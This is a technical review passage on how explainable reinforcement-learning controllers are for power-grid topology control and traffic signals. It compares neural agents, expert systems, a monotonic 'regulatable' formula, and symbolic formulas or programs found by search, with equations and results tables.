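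All ten leading teams in each track simulated candidate actions before choosing one. Marot and colleagues conclude that the designers did not fully trust decisions made by reinforcement learning alone. In the first competition, however, one of the two winning agents never used the simulator during the test. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) reports that this agent ended up acting at only two substations.

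An engineer can therefore use the threshold to explain why an agent stayed idle, and the simulated loadings to explain why it chose one shortlisted action over another. But the engineer cannot explain why those actions were on the shortlist, because a neural network selects them and nobody can read how it does so.

### Results up to August 2026

Baidu's agent scored 59.26 in the robustness track and 51.06 in the adaptability track. Every agent failed to complete the same nine of the 24 weeks in the first track and the same seven in the second. The organisers judged some of these weeks impossible to complete with the actions available.

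The 2022 winner replaced the one-step check with a deeper search modelled on AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go. It explores a tree of possible action sequences in the simulator. At each branching point $s$ it follows the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average reward the search has found after action $a$, $P(s,a)$ is the probability the neural network gives that action, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant that controls exploration. The first term favours actions that have worked well so far, and the second favours actions that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

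*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, August 2026) tested variants of this method on the 14-substation grid. The best search agent kept the grid running for 98.43 percent of a four-week episode on average, compared with 91.80 percent for the strongest PPO agent and 10.5 percent for doing nothing. The two agents' scores are averages of each training run's peak, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. The search agent needed about 40 million training steps, against 100,000 for PPO.

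With this result, the smallest competition grid is nearly solved, but larger ones remain difficult. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) tested a version of the 2023 winner, limited to topology actions, on the 118-substation grid against an opponent that could cut up to three lines at once. It survived an average of 718 of 2,017 steps, or about two and a half days of a week. That average covers only five test weeks, but a plain PPO agent lasted 113 steps in the same weeks.

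### What "superhuman" meant

The organisers called Baidu's agent "super-human" after its performance in one difficult December week in the robustness track. At six in the morning the opponent cut a very-high-voltage line that supplied one corner of the grid, and the power moved onto smaller lines. Only Baidu's agent survived the attack. Over four hours it took 20 actions across seven substations, some in coordinated sequences of three to five.

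Marot and colleagues explain that human operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions, so some of the agent's sequences could count as superhuman in this sense. Their analysis doesn't include an operator attempting the same week. They report that the agent later failed after another attack, which a human could most probably have handled, and they recommend using such an agent as an assistant.

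Baidu's agent performed one task, taking its actions one after another, but *Wanted*, Behr's article for E&E News, reported that it had managed five simultaneous grid tasks, where most people can do two things at once. The organisers had called the length of the agent's action sequences superhuman, and that length also made the sequences hard for people to analyse. An agent that solved the same emergency in two obvious moves would not have earned the label, although operators would probably have preferred it.

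### Counting the choices

A substation in these competitions has two busbars, the conductors to which line ends, generators and loads connect. With $n$ elements, each on either busbar, there are $2^n$ assignments. Swapping the names of the two busbars makes no electrical difference, so every arrangement appears twice in this count, which leaves

$$\frac{2^n}{2} = 2^{n-1}$$

distinct assignments. For seven elements, that is 64.

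Some of these assignments are invalid because they leave a generator or load on a busbar with no line. If $m$ of the $n$ elements are generators, loads or batteries, van der Sar and colleagues give the number of valid assignments as $2^{n-1} - (2^m - 1)$. With five lines, one generator and one load, this is 64 − 3 = 61. A stricter filter leaves 41 by requiring at least two lines on every busbar in use, so that losing one line cannot isolate anything.

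The choices multiply across substations. Ten substations with seven elements each have $64^{10}$, or about $10^{18}$, joint assignments, including invalid ones. The 14-substation grid has 56 elements, which are the 40 ends of its 20 lines plus 16 generators and loads. Counting mirror images once gives $2^{56-14} = 2^{42}$, or about 4.4 trillion, layouts.

An agent that can change only one substation per step has a much shorter list of actions, because the options at different substations add up instead of multiplying. Even so, the list grows from 150 actions on a 14-substation grid to 66,810 on the 36-substation grid. Large substations cause most of this growth, because each extra element doubles the number of assignments, and a substation with 17 elements has 65,536. There are about $3 \times 10^{14}$ possible sequences of three actions on the larger grid, ignoring the waiting times.

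An operator who asks why the agent chose one action usually wants to know why it did not choose another. Huawei's agent had 208 of 66,810 actions available, or 0.3 percent. The designers' selection procedure had removed most alternatives before training, so explaining the neural network would not account for their absence. Van der Sar and colleagues warn that such procedures can discard actions that do little alone but are valuable in combination. On the small grid, Zetto and colleagues' agent did better with 203 actions than with the 82 that passed the stricter two-line filter.

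### What makes the ranking opaque

The ranking of actions is hard to explain partly because the network spreads each measurement over a very large number of weights. Baidu's network has a few million. A network of similar size could have 500 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and a score for each of 1,000 actions, which comes to about 2.5 million weights. The loading of a single line would enter through 1,000 of them, one for each unit in the first layer, and every unit would mix it with the other 499 inputs. The second layer would mix the results again. As in the much smaller traffic-signal network, no single weight stands for a rule that an engineer could check. The last stage of Baidu's training was an evolutionary search, which changes the weights and keeps changes that improve the result. This added about ten points to the score, but the only recorded reason for the final weights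 is that the agent survived longer with them.

Many of the measurements also rise and fall together. In the 2019 competition, every load followed the French national consumption curve multiplied by its own fixed factor. Suppose town A always uses twice as much power as town B, so that $x_A = 2x_B$. Then for any number $k$,

$$w_A x_A + w_B x_B = (w_A + k)\,x_A + (w_B - 2k)\,x_B .$$

A network can shift weight from one town to the other without changing its output on any training example. One trained network might rely entirely on town A and another on town B, and they would rank actions identically on those examples. There is therefore no definite answer in this data to which town's demand caused an action, and a feature attribution that names one of them may only reflect chance in training. If a factory closes in town A and demand in the two towns stops moving together, the two networks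 will behave differently.

The time of day creates a similar problem. In 50 simulated months from the 2019 data, with no agent acting, there were 3,230 line overloads on Wednesdays between 6pm and 10pm and none on any day between 2am and 6am. A neural network that receives both the clock and the line loadings could learn to prepare for the evening peak from either. Baidu's 2020 agent was one of the few leading agents that used calendar information. Giving the network fewer inputs reduces the ambiguity about which input it relies on, and need not reduce performance. Zetto and colleagues found that training was fastest and most stable with line loadings alone, and the peak result was slightly better than with every available measurement (7,340 steps against 7,287).

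The benefit of an action may come many steps later. In the 2019 competition, an agent had to wait three steps, or 15 minutes, before using the same substation again. Suppose a line is loaded to 1.05, and switching substation A would lower this to 0.85, while switching substation B would lower it to 0.95. B is still the better choice if rising evening demand is about to overload another line that only A can relieve, because using A now would make it unavailable when the agent needs it. An agent trained on many such evenings may correctly rank B first, although nothing in the present measurements shows the later problem directly. Training reduces those evenings to a higher score for B and leaves no record of them in the network that an operator could inspect.

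The one-step check makes the choice even harder to explain. If A and B both reach the shortlist in an agent built like Baidu's, the check picks A, because A gives the lower loading five minutes later. Anything the neural network has learned about later steps can therefore affect the result only by keeping A off the shortlist. An operator reading the simulated loadings would then see why B was chosen over the other candidates, but not why A was missing.

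Switching at one substation can also change the flow on a line far away. Engineers measure such effects with line outage distribution factors. If line $i$ carries a flow $f_i$ and has a factor $d_{ji}$ for line $j$, then disconnecting $i$ changes the flow on $j$ to approximately

$$f_j' = f_j + d_{ji} f_i .$$

Suppose line $j$ carries 110 megawatts against a limit of 100, and a line several substations away carries 80 megawatts with a factor of −0.25. Disconnecting the distant line reduces the flow on line $j$ by 20 megawatts, to 90. The calculation is short once someone has chosen the right pair of lines. But an operator looking at a map would see an overload in one region and a disconnection in another, with no visible link between them. The factor also depends on how the rest of the grid is connected, so disconnecting the same line may not help after the next topology action.

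Finally, the reward combines several aims in one number. The 2019 score was meant to represent spare capacity across the whole grid. It was a sum over all lines, in which a line with loading $\rho$ contributed $1-\rho^2$ if $\rho$ was below 1 and zero otherwise. Two lines loaded at 0.8 score 0.36 each, or 0.72 together. If an action shifts power so that one is at 1.05 and the other at 0.2, the total rises to 0.96 even though one line is now overloaded. The score penalized this only if a cascade of failures followed. Reducing an overload from 1.4 to 1.1 also earned nothing, since both loadings score zero. The team behind the agent that ignored the simulator replaced this score with its own reward for training.

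Other designers added more terms to the reward. The third-placed agent of 2020 was trained on a weighted sum of operating costs, overloads, distance from the standard layout and spare line capacity, with weights of 30, 200, 20 and 3. When such an agent leaves a substation alone, an observer cannot tell from its output whether switching would have been risky, expensive or just too far from the standard layout. Zetto and colleagues found that this mixture also performed badly on the small grid. Their agent reached 4,484 steps with it, and 7,937 with a reward of 1 for each step that the grid survived. A survival reward makes the agent's aim easy to state, but it leaves out costs and safety margins that a real operator has to consider.

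### The grid is complex without a neural network

Some of the difficulty would remain even without the neural network. The organisers of the 2019 competition calculated a near-upper bound on the possible score without using learning. They ran each test scenario under thousands of layouts, recorded each layout's score at every step, and linked the layouts between which the rules allowed a switch. The best plan was the path through these links with the highest total score. They could do this because they knew the whole future of each scenario, which no agent does.

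Anyone can check each step of this calculation, but the resulting plan is hard to justify to an operator. The plan switches something every two or three steps on average, and the reason for each switch is that it belongs to the best of an enormous number of paths. Conventional optimisation has the same limitation. A solver may show that no better plan exists, or that it found none in the time available, without explaining the plan in terms of particular lines and substations. Human plans are not always easier to justify. Van der Sar and colleagues note that operators often rely on experience to solve problems in real time because simulation is computationally demanding. An operator may therefore find it hard to say why a familiar switch is right today.

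A neural network adds a separate difficulty because its ranking of actions cannot be explained in one sentence. An agent that simulates every action and takes the one with the lowest maximum loading five minutes later follows a rule that can be, and anyone can run it again. An operator may still not understand why splitting a particular substation lowers that loading. Researchers have tried replacing the network with a decision tree distilled from it, which addresses the opacity of the ranking but does not simplify the power flows.

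### Learned agents against rules and search

The competitions also show how much the unreadable part adds to performance, because several entrants did not use it. The first three rows of the table compare the best or joint-best learned agent with the leading expert system that the organisers describe. The last two rows come from Dogoulis and Cordy, who compared a plain PPO agent with exhaustive one-step simulation.

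| Test | Learned agent | Agent without learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, 14 substations (0 = doing nothing, 100 = near-upper bound) | 72.3 | 42.8 |
| 2020, 36 substations with attacks (competition score) | 59.26 | 41.38 |
| 2020, 118 substations (competition score) | 51.06 | 49.32 |
| 2026, 14 substations (steps survived out of 2,017) | 1,679 | 2,017 |
| 2026, 36 substations (average reward) | 120,541 | 158,549 |

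The learned agents in the first three rows also used rules and simulation, so these results show what a network adds to such a system. In 2019 the network helped considerably. The learned agent beat the expert system in seven of ten scenarios and tied it in one. On a larger set of month-long scenarios, the learned agent failed five times and the expert system nine times. The agent that relied on its network without consulting the simulator failed 11 times.

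On the 118-substation grid in 2020, the advantage nearly disappeared. The expert system in second place worked through an ordered list of 200 actions in the simulator. It finished an average of 1.74 points per week behind Baidu, or about 42 points over 24 weeks, which is roughly half of what an agent earned for getting through a single week. Agents without learning also took second and third place in 2022. The runner-up's designers had tried reinforcement learning but could not improve on their search with it.

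In 2026, PPO without a simulator to check its choices did worse than exhaustive one-step simulation on both of the smaller grids. The method with the more readable rule therefore performed better in these tests, although the size of the difference is uncertain because there were only five test weeks per grid. Zetto and colleagues found something similar when they ran their own agent's tree search without guidance from the network. It reached 7,220 steps, compared with 7,250 for the original guided version. They suggest that the skill of such agents may come more from the search and the engineering rules than from the learned policy.

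The main argument for keeping a neural network is speed. In 2019 the organisers allowed agents only ten times the running time of an agent that did nothing, and the expert systems and tree searches had to cut their exploration short to meet this limit. In Dogoulis and Cordy's tests on the 36-substation grid, exhaustive simulation took an average of 184 milliseconds per step, while PPO took 4. Both are fast enough when decisions are five minutes apart. But a control room working to the N-1 rule would also have to test each action against the loss of each line. With 66,810 actions and 59 lines, that is about 3.9 million power-flow calculations for one decision, on a grid much smaller than a national one. A neural network that produces a good shortlist in milliseconds would make the check feasible, even if nobody could explain how it chose the list.

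## A traffic signal controller limited to a readable function

A controller has far fewer options at a road junction than on a power grid. Even a large junction has only about ten signal phases, so a formula can score all of them at each decision, without a neural network to narrow them down first. Ault and colleagues built a controller of this kind in 2019 and published it in 2020. They trained it by reinforcement learning but restricted it to a formula that a traffic engineer can read and adjust. Road agencies are liable for drivers' safety, so the team expected them to reject any controller they could not interpret and regulate.

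### What makes a policy regulatable

The controller calculates a score, called precedence, for each phase and gives green to the phase with the highest score. Ault and colleagues call such a policy "regulatable" if every score is monotonic in every input, meaning that raising one input while holding the others fixed always moves the score in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. For a score $g$ with inputs $s_1, s_2, \dots$, the derivative $\partial g/\partial s_i$ must exist and never change sign.

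A neural network has no such guarantee, so a fifth waiting car might raise a phase's score and a sixth might lower it. With a regulatable policy, an engineer can trace a change of lights to changes in the inputs, such as a longer southbound queue and a shorter eastbound one.

Monotonicity and simplicity are different properties, however. A rule that extends a green light only when three to eight cars are approaching is easy to read but fails the monotonicity test, while a monotonic formula with ten thousand terms would pass.

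The team's own formula is a sum of powers, which they class as a polynomial although the exponents need not be whole numbers:

$$g(s,\Phi) = m_\Phi \sum_{\varphi \in \Phi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{6} \left(w_i\, s_{\varphi,i}\right)^{p_i}$$

Here $\Phi$ is a phase and $\varphi$ is one of the two movements in it. The six measurements $s_{\varphi,i}$, taken from the lanes that serve the movement, are the number of stopped vehicles, the number approaching, the total and average waiting time of stopped vehicles, the number of stopped vehicles per lane, and the average speed of approaching vehicles. Training sets a separate weight $w$ and exponent $p$ for each measurement of each movement in each phase. The multiplier $m_\Phi$ depends on how much clearance time a switch to the phase would need. A low value for switches that need a full all-red interval discourages frequent switching.

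With an exponent of 1 and a weight of 2 on stopped vehicles, each extra stopped car adds 2 to the sum. With an exponent of 2, doubling the queue quadruples its contribution, and with an exponent of 0.5, doubling it adds only 41 percent. Because the measurements are never negative, each term with a positive weight can only rise or only fall as its measurement grows.

Each phase has 32 adjustable numbers, 24 for its two movements and 8 for the clearance multiplier. The junction in the experiment has 11 phases, so there are 352 numbers in total. Nobody could keep them all in mind, but an engineer can write out any single decision as 11 sums of 12 terms.

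The monotonicity test also misses some cases because it changes one input at a time, while a real car changes several. Suppose two stopped cars have waited an average of 30 seconds. When a third car stops, the average falls to 20. If the weight on average waiting time is 1, the weight on the number of stopped cars is 2, and the other weights are zero, the score rises by 2 for the extra car and falls by 10 for the shorter average wait, a net drop of 8. An engineer reading the positive weights would probably not expect the score to fall when a car joins the queue.

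### Choosing between two phases

In an invented example, the main road has a green light and the controller must decide whether to switch to the side road. Only stopped and approaching cars count, all exponents are 1, and switching has a multiplier of 0.8.

| | Main road | Side road |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped cars × weight | 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 | 8 × 2.0 = 16.0 |
| Approaching cars × weight | 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
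| Sum | 15.5 | 17.5 |
| Clearance multiplier | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Score | 15.5 | 14.0 |

The main road keeps its green. If nothing else changes, a ninth stopped car on the side road raises the side road's score to 0.8 × 19.5 = 15.6, and the lights switch.

Suppose a queue of more than seven cars blocks the entrance to a fire station. The engineer wants the signal to switch at seven, so she raises the side road's weight on stopped cars from 2.0 to 2.6. Seven cars then score 0.8 × (18.2 + 1.5) = 15.8, which is enough to trigger the switch, but six score only 13.7. The engineer can work this out on paper and can be sure that, in any given situation, the new weight never lowers the side road's score.

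The effect on average delay is harder to predict, because interrupting the main road earlier changes the queues that later decisions depend on. The engineer still needs a simulation to estimate it. The full formula also has separate weights for the same movement in different phases. At a standard four-way junction, each movement belongs to two phases, so the engineer would have to change both weights.

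Ault and colleagues give an example with trained values. Westbound traffic has a green light with a score of 22.53, against 19.31 for eastbound traffic, although cars are piling up in the eastbound left-turn lane. The largest contribution, 11.04, comes from the speed of vehicles approaching in the westbound left-turn lane. The eastbound left-turn queue contributes only 5.32. If that lane is too short for its usual traffic, an engineer can raise the weight on its queue. An increase of about 61 percent would be enough to reverse this decision.

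### Training the formula with a neural teacher

Ault and colleagues found that they could not train the formula to produce a reasonable policy by substituting it for the neural network in deep Q-learning, even in artificially light traffic. A Q-value has to predict rewards well into the future, and the formula was too rigid to represent the intermediate estimates produced during learning.

They therefore kept a neural network to estimate the Q-values and used the formula to choose the actions. This works because Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose. Every training step has three parts:

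1. The formula $G$ scores the phases, and the controller activates the best one, or occasionally a random one.
2. The program stores the outcome in memory and updates the network $Q$, as in ordinary DQN.
3. It draws further batches from memory and adjusts the formula's weights and exponents to bring $G$ closer to $Q$.

This is policy distillation, except that the student formula controls the junction from the start, so many of the training examples come from situations that result from its own control.

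The team tried three versions of the last part. One of them, Deep Regulatable Q-learning (DRQ), trains the formula to match the network's Q-values, such as −4, −5 and −7 for three phases, by penalising the squared error. DRQ performed much worse than the other two because the formula could not fit the values well.

Deep Regulatable Softmax Q-learning (DRSQ) first turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

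$$X_a = \frac{e^{Q_a}}{\sum_b e^{Q_b}}$$

The three shares are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and training pushes the formula's softmax shares towards them. Adding a constant to every score leaves the shares unchanged, so the formula has to match only the differences between the Q-values and no longer their level.

Deep Regulatable Hardmax Q-learning (DRHQ) drops that requirement as well. It sets the target to 1 for the network's preferred phase and 0 for the rest, and minimises $-\ln Z_{\text{best}}$, where $Z_{\text{best}}$ is the formula's softmax share for the preferred phase. If the network prefers the first of three phases and the formula scores them 12, 9 and 8, this share is 0.94 and the loss is 0.07. Scores of 9, 12 and 8 give a share of 0.05 and a loss of 3.1. The formula only has to rank the right phase first, which is enough for a policy.

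DRHQ discards the network's estimate of how much each choice matters. Q-values of −4.00 and −4.01 produce the same target as −4 and −40. Because the formula has limited flexibility, it may fit near-ties correctly but get a more important decision wrong.

### Results at one junction in Utah

The experiment simulated the junction of State Street and East 4500 South in Murray, Utah, which typically handles more than 50,000 vehicles a day. Ault and colleagues took the vehicle counts that Utah's transport department publishes in five-minute intervals and fed them into SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. They used three days from 2019, which had 45,112, 51,298 and 61,261 vehicles. Each training episode covered one day from 7am to 9pm, and the team repeated each experiment 30 times with different random seeds.

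They also trained the formula with PPO and with CMA-ES. In the PPO version, the formula was the actor and a neural network was the critic. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that tries batches of parameter settings and then searches around the best ones.

| Method for training the formula | Episodes to match actuated control, low and medium traffic | Episodes to match it, high traffic |
|---|---|---|
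| DRHQ | 1 | 20 |
| DRSQ | 1 | 20 |
| PPO | about 15 | never did |
| CMA-ES | at least 600 (medium traffic) | similar trend |

DRHQ reduced average delay by up to 19.4 percent compared with actuated control. It did slightly better than DRSQ in light traffic and about equally well otherwise. An ordinary DQN, with the neural network choosing the phases, did better than both.

Part of that difference comes from training rather than the formula. With CMA-ES, the same formula reduced delay by up to 30 percent and was competitive with the neural network on all three days. The performance gap between this formula at its best and a good neural policy may therefore be small at this junction, and DRHQ did not find the formula's best settings. CMA-ES had the advantage of optimising measured delay directly, while the other methods used waiting time as an approximation. CMA-ES is also unusable on a live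 junction, because its early trials included some terrible settings and it needed nearly 4,000 further simulated days to become stable.

The choice of formula mattered a great deal. The team also tried a standard polynomial and a Fourier series, which adds up waves of different frequencies. Neither could clear all the vehicles by the end of the simulated day, even after more than 100 rounds of CMA-ES. Someone who tested only these two would have concluded that readable functions cannot control a busy junction.

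Ault and colleagues attribute PPO's poor results to its small updates, which make learning slow and can leave it stuck at a mediocre policy. DRHQ also has more to learn from, because the network provides a preferred phase for any state in a memory of up to 100,000 steps, whereas PPO has to estimate from recent rewards whether its own choices were good.

This is weak evidence against policy-gradient training in general, because the team carried over most of PPO's settings from the Q-learning experiments. Ault and Sharon's *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* later compared neural versions of both methods on six simulated tasks in Cologne and Ingolstadt. PPO had the lowest delay on four tasks when judged by its best training episode, but it failed to converge on two. Over the last ten episodes, DQN was ahead on five of the six tasks.

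### How strong the baseline was

The 19.4 percent improvement was measured against the actuated controller that came with SUMO, which served the phases in a fixed order and could hold a green for up to 300 seconds. A real corridor in Atlanta completes its whole cycle in 120 seconds during the evening peak. The formula could choose any phase next and had data on speeds and waiting times, while an actuated controller mainly reacts to whether cars are still arriving. The improvement therefore reflects training, a free choice of phase and better sensors, and it would probably have been smaller against a well-tuned actuated controller.

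The freedom to choose phases in any order may matter less than it seems. Al Rafi and colleagues tested neural policies under American sequencing rules that the policies had not been trained with. Some of these rules forbid about 43 percent of phase changes, yet the resulting performance losses were among the smallest in their tests. Among sensor faults, shortening the stretch of road that the detectors cover caused the largest median loss. This fault would also affect a formula that counts approaching cars.

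The training episodes replayed the same day's demand with new random arrivals, so the results do not show how a formula trained on a Wednesday in May would handle a Friday in June. The test also covered only one junction, although the Utah database covers more than 2,000. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same source to build a set of Salt Lake City junctions for testing signal controllers. That set would be a better test of the formula too.

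### Neural controllers against well-tuned conventional ones

Recent simulations suggest that neural controllers do improve on well-tuned conventional ones, but unevenly. If the improvement is very small, a city loses little by requiring a readable policy.

The most realistic baseline comes from Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2025), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They modelled seven junctions on North Avenue in Atlanta, calibrated the simulated driving against drone footage, and ran the city's actual signal plans in an emulator of the controller software. Their neural PPO policies cut travel time by only 2 percent in the direction that engineers had favoured in the plans, and by 24 percent in the other. Delays on the cross streets also fell. However, the traffic counts came from a single day, and they acknowledge that the plans may not have been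 designed for that kind of day.

The 2026 study by Kwesiga and colleagues, which found delay reductions of 11 to 32 percent, used a hypothetical junction but optimised the actuated timings for each traffic pattern. It also limited demand to between 50 and 105 percent of capacity. Below that range, minimum green times largely determine what any controller does. Well above capacity, most greens run to their maximum and both controllers behave much like fixed-time control. A neural policy can therefore help most when demand is between these extremes.

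Max-pressure control is a harder baseline to interpret because its results depend heavily on its settings. On a single junction in *LightSim* (2026), a lightweight traffic simulator, DQN scored −5.23 per step, fixed-time control −13.94 and max-pressure −24.60. The max-pressure controller had a minimum green of only five seconds, so it may have lost much of its time to yellow lights. On an arterial road in the same study, max-pressure did best of the controllers compared in both LightSim and SUMO. *sumoITScontrol* (2026), a collection of signal controllers for SUMO, leaves out reinforcement learning on the grounds that comparisons with it reflect tuning for the scenario more than the type of control.

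Neural methods also differ greatly from one another. On the Cologne corridor, Ault and Sharon measured average delays from 22 to 84 seconds for four of them, even when counting only each method's best episode. Choosing the wrong neural method there would add far more delay than the difference between a formula and a network in Murray.

The strongest recent case for an opaque component involves whole networks disrupted by accidents. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses neural networks to predict how queues would respond to possible sequences of phases, then searches for the best sequence. On 21 simulated junctions, the planner reduced travel time by 13 percent compared with max-pressure control that had the same measurements of upstream queues. When the team replaced the neural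 predictions with calibrated traffic-flow formulas, travel time rose by 31 to 34 percent. A formula that scores one junction's phases from its own lanes cannot predict how queues would respond to a sequence of phases.

Ault and colleagues cite studies that attribute 12 to 55 percent of commuting time to delays at signals. Cutting that delay by 19.4 percent at every junction on the route would shorten an ordinary commute modestly, by 2 to 11 percent. According to *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), properly calibrated conventional adaptive systems can already improve travel times by up to 10 to 20 percent.

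None of these later comparisons includes the readable formula. Ault and Sharon used only the neural network from the Murray experiment and quote 19.4 percent as its result, although the original paper reports that figure for DRHQ. Testing the formula on newer benchmarks could also show how easily engineers can correct it. In the 2026 study by Kwesiga and colleagues, a neural policy facing an unfamiliar traffic pattern kept vehicles in two left turns, each with 60 vehicles an hour, waiting slightly longer than actuated control did. Its reward added up the delay of all vehicles, so small flows counted for little. An engineer would have to change the reward and retrain the network to fix this, but with the formula, raising the weights for those two lanes might be enough.

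## Traffic signal rules found by searching formulas and programs

Ault and colleagues chose the form of their formula by hand and used training only to set its parameters. More recent methods also automate the choice of form. Their designers define a small language of allowed expressions, and a search program generates candidates in that language, tests them in a traffic simulator and keeps those that perform best.

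Four such methods, published between 2024 and 2026, give green to the phase with the highest score, as max-pressure control does. In three of them, a formula or program found by the search scores each movement, and a phase's score is the sum of its movements' scores. The most recent method scores whole phases directly. Every junction in a network uses the same formula or program, applied to the lanes leading into and out of it. Researchers tested all four in CityFlow, an open-source traffic simulator.

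### How the searches work

Gu, Zhang and colleagues, in *π-Light* (2024), search for short programs. Each program uses traffic counts from one incoming lane and the outgoing lane it feeds. It starts with a score of zero and adds or subtracts these counts, which it may multiply by a constant. The counts are all vehicles on a lane, the waiting vehicles, and the vehicles within a chosen distance of the junction. An instruction can depend on a condition, such as more than 12 vehicles being on the outgoing lane. Programs cannot multiply two counts together, because the team wanted people to be able to interpret them. A program can have at most six instructions or if-statements in sequence, and a depth limit of two restricts the nesting of if-statements.

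The search begins with an empty program and changes one thing at a time. It can add an instruction, multiply a count by a constant, or make an instruction conditional, with or without an alternative. Each new program controls the simulated signals for one episode, and its reward is 1 divided by the average travel time. If the program contains constants, a separate optimiser tries between four and ten settings for them. To decide which program to extend next, Monte Carlo tree search picks the one with the highest value of

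$$r(j) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(k)}{N(j)}} .$$

Here $r(j)$ is the best reward found so far for program $j$ or any program grown from it, $N(j)$ is the number of times the search has visited $j$, $N(k)$ is the same count for the program that $j$ grew from, and $C$ sets how much the search explores. The power-grid agents used a similar formula with the average reward. π-Light uses the best reward because its designers need only one good program, even if many similar ones are bad.

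Liao, Mei and Zhang (2025), in *GPLight+*, use genetic programming to evolve formulas. The formulas combine the four arithmetic operations, constants between −1 and 1, and the counts of waiting vehicles and of all vehicles on the incoming lane and the three lanes of the road beyond. Each formula is a tree at most six levels deep, a loose limit because a full tree of that depth contains dozens of operations. The search creates 100 random formulas and tests each by having it control the network for a simulated hour. It then repeatedly draws three at random and takes the one with the shortest travel time as a parent. Most offspring combine branches of two parents, about a tenth have one branch replaced at random, and the best formula passes to the next generation unchanged. The search runs for 51 generations, or about 5,100 simulations, which took about 25 hours on 20 processors for the largest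 network.

GPLight+ also corrects a flaw in the team's earlier method, which evolved one formula for a whole phase, so the score could depend on which of the phase's two movements came first. For example, if the formula were twice the first queue plus the second, queues of 10 and 4 would score 24 but queues of 4 and 10 would score 18, although the phase serves 14 cars either way. GPLight+ instead evolves a formula for a single movement, applies it to each movement and adds the two results, so the order has no effect. This change halves the number of inputs, and it shortened travel times on five of six traffic records.

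The same three researchers switched to Monte Carlo tree search a few months later. Liao, Mei and Zhang (2025), in *SymLight*, build each formula from left to right out of single symbols. Eight of them are traffic measurements, and the rest are addition, negation, multiplication, division, minimum and maximum. The search keeps track of how many places in the formula are still empty:

$$\text{empty places} = 1 + \text{inputs required by all symbols so far} - \text{number of symbols so far}.$$

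A multiplication sign requires two inputs, so it leaves 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 empty places. If the search fills them with a measurement $LI$ and another multiplication sign, there are again 1 + 4 − 3 = 2 empty places. Putting a measurement $DI$ in both brings the count to zero and completes the formula $LI \times DI^2$.

Once a formula has six operators, the search can add only measurements. About four trillion formulas with six two-input operators are still possible, though many are equivalent, and the search simulates only 500. It therefore completes its formulas with combinations of symbols that occurred often in the ten best formulas so far. It also divides each reward, the reciprocal of travel time, by the best one found, because differences between the raw rewards could be too small to matter next to the exploration term. For example, travel times of 90 and 120 seconds give rewards of 0.011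 and 0.008, which become 1 and 0.75 if 90 seconds is the best time found.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, start from a trained neural controller and extract a formula from it. Their method, PPL-TSC, is a form of policy distillation in which a large language model writes the student:

1. The neural teacher controls the simulated network while a program records each situation and the phase chosen.
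2. The language model receives a description of the available measurements and writes a short Python function that scores a phase.
3. A checking program tests whether the function runs, returns finite numbers and follows basic traffic logic. For example, more demand must not lower a phase's score, and a phase must not lose points for being green already. Functions that fail go back to the language model with a description of the error.
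4. An optimiser adds a constant to each phase's score at each junction, choosing the constants that make the student agree with its teacher most often.
5. The student controls the simulated network itself. It replaces the function it was developed from only if its combined score for fidelity and travel time is higher.

One search with five functions and five generations costs about four US cents in language-model fees. The method has no explicit limit on formula length, although the published examples have only two to four terms. The results depend on the language model used. In one Los Angeles test, the best combined scores from six models ranged from 0.93 to 1.30 out of a possible 2.

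The combined score can make the search keep a slower controller over a faster one, because it adds fidelity to a performance term that equals 1 whenever the student is at least as fast as its teacher. A student that agrees with its teacher 90 percent of the time and is 10 percent slower scores 0.90 + 0.905 = 1.805, while one that agrees 75 percent of the time and is 10 percent faster scores 0.75 + 1 = 1.75.

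### Travel times, transfer and hardware

Times in the table are average seconds per vehicle. Those marked with an asterisk come from the SymLight paper, which used ten versions of the recorded traffic on each road network. They can be compared with one another. Those marked with a dagger come from the extraction paper, which used five versions, and are only roughly comparable with the rest. The unmarked times in the sixth row come from the GPLight+ paper and a different, much larger Manhattan network, so they can be compared only within that row. MPLight is a controller that uses one neural network for all junctions, and the formulas in the last column were extracted from it.

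| Test | Max-pressure | MPLight | π-Light | GPLight+ | SymLight | Extracted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou1 (1 junction) | 121.2* | 119.6* | 92.3* | 91.9* | 90.1* | 97.3† |
| Hangzhou2 (1 junction) | 138.7* | 122.6* | 119.2* | 119.4* | 118.8* | 122.0† |
| Los Angeles | 588.2* | 578.0* | 446.1* | cannot run | 410.3* | 579.9† |
| Manhattan (48 junctions) | 315.8* | 195.6* | 205.4* | 197.3* | below 193.1* | 197.7† |
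| Trained on Hangzhou2, tested in Los Angeles | 588.2* (needs no training) | 865.2* | 487.3* | cannot run | 461.8* | 454.3† (median) |
| Manhattan (196 junctions) | 1,335.8 | 1,240.8 | not tested | 1,181.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Storage; calculations per decision | minimal | 5,476 bytes; 183,676 | fits a chip with 512 bytes | fits the same chip | fits the same chip | 28 bytes; 62 |

GPLight+ cannot run on the Los Angeles network because it requires every junction to have the same set of phases. The dagger values for Los Angeles need extra caution because Xie and colleagues describe that network as a grid of 16 junctions, while the others describe it as four junctions in a row.

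SymLight has the lowest times among the comparable results, though its lead over π-Light depends partly on which π-Light run is used. Gu and colleagues reported 90.5 seconds for π-Light on Hangzhou1, almost the same as SymLight's 90.1, and 437 seconds in Los Angeles, where SymLight's time is still clearly lower.

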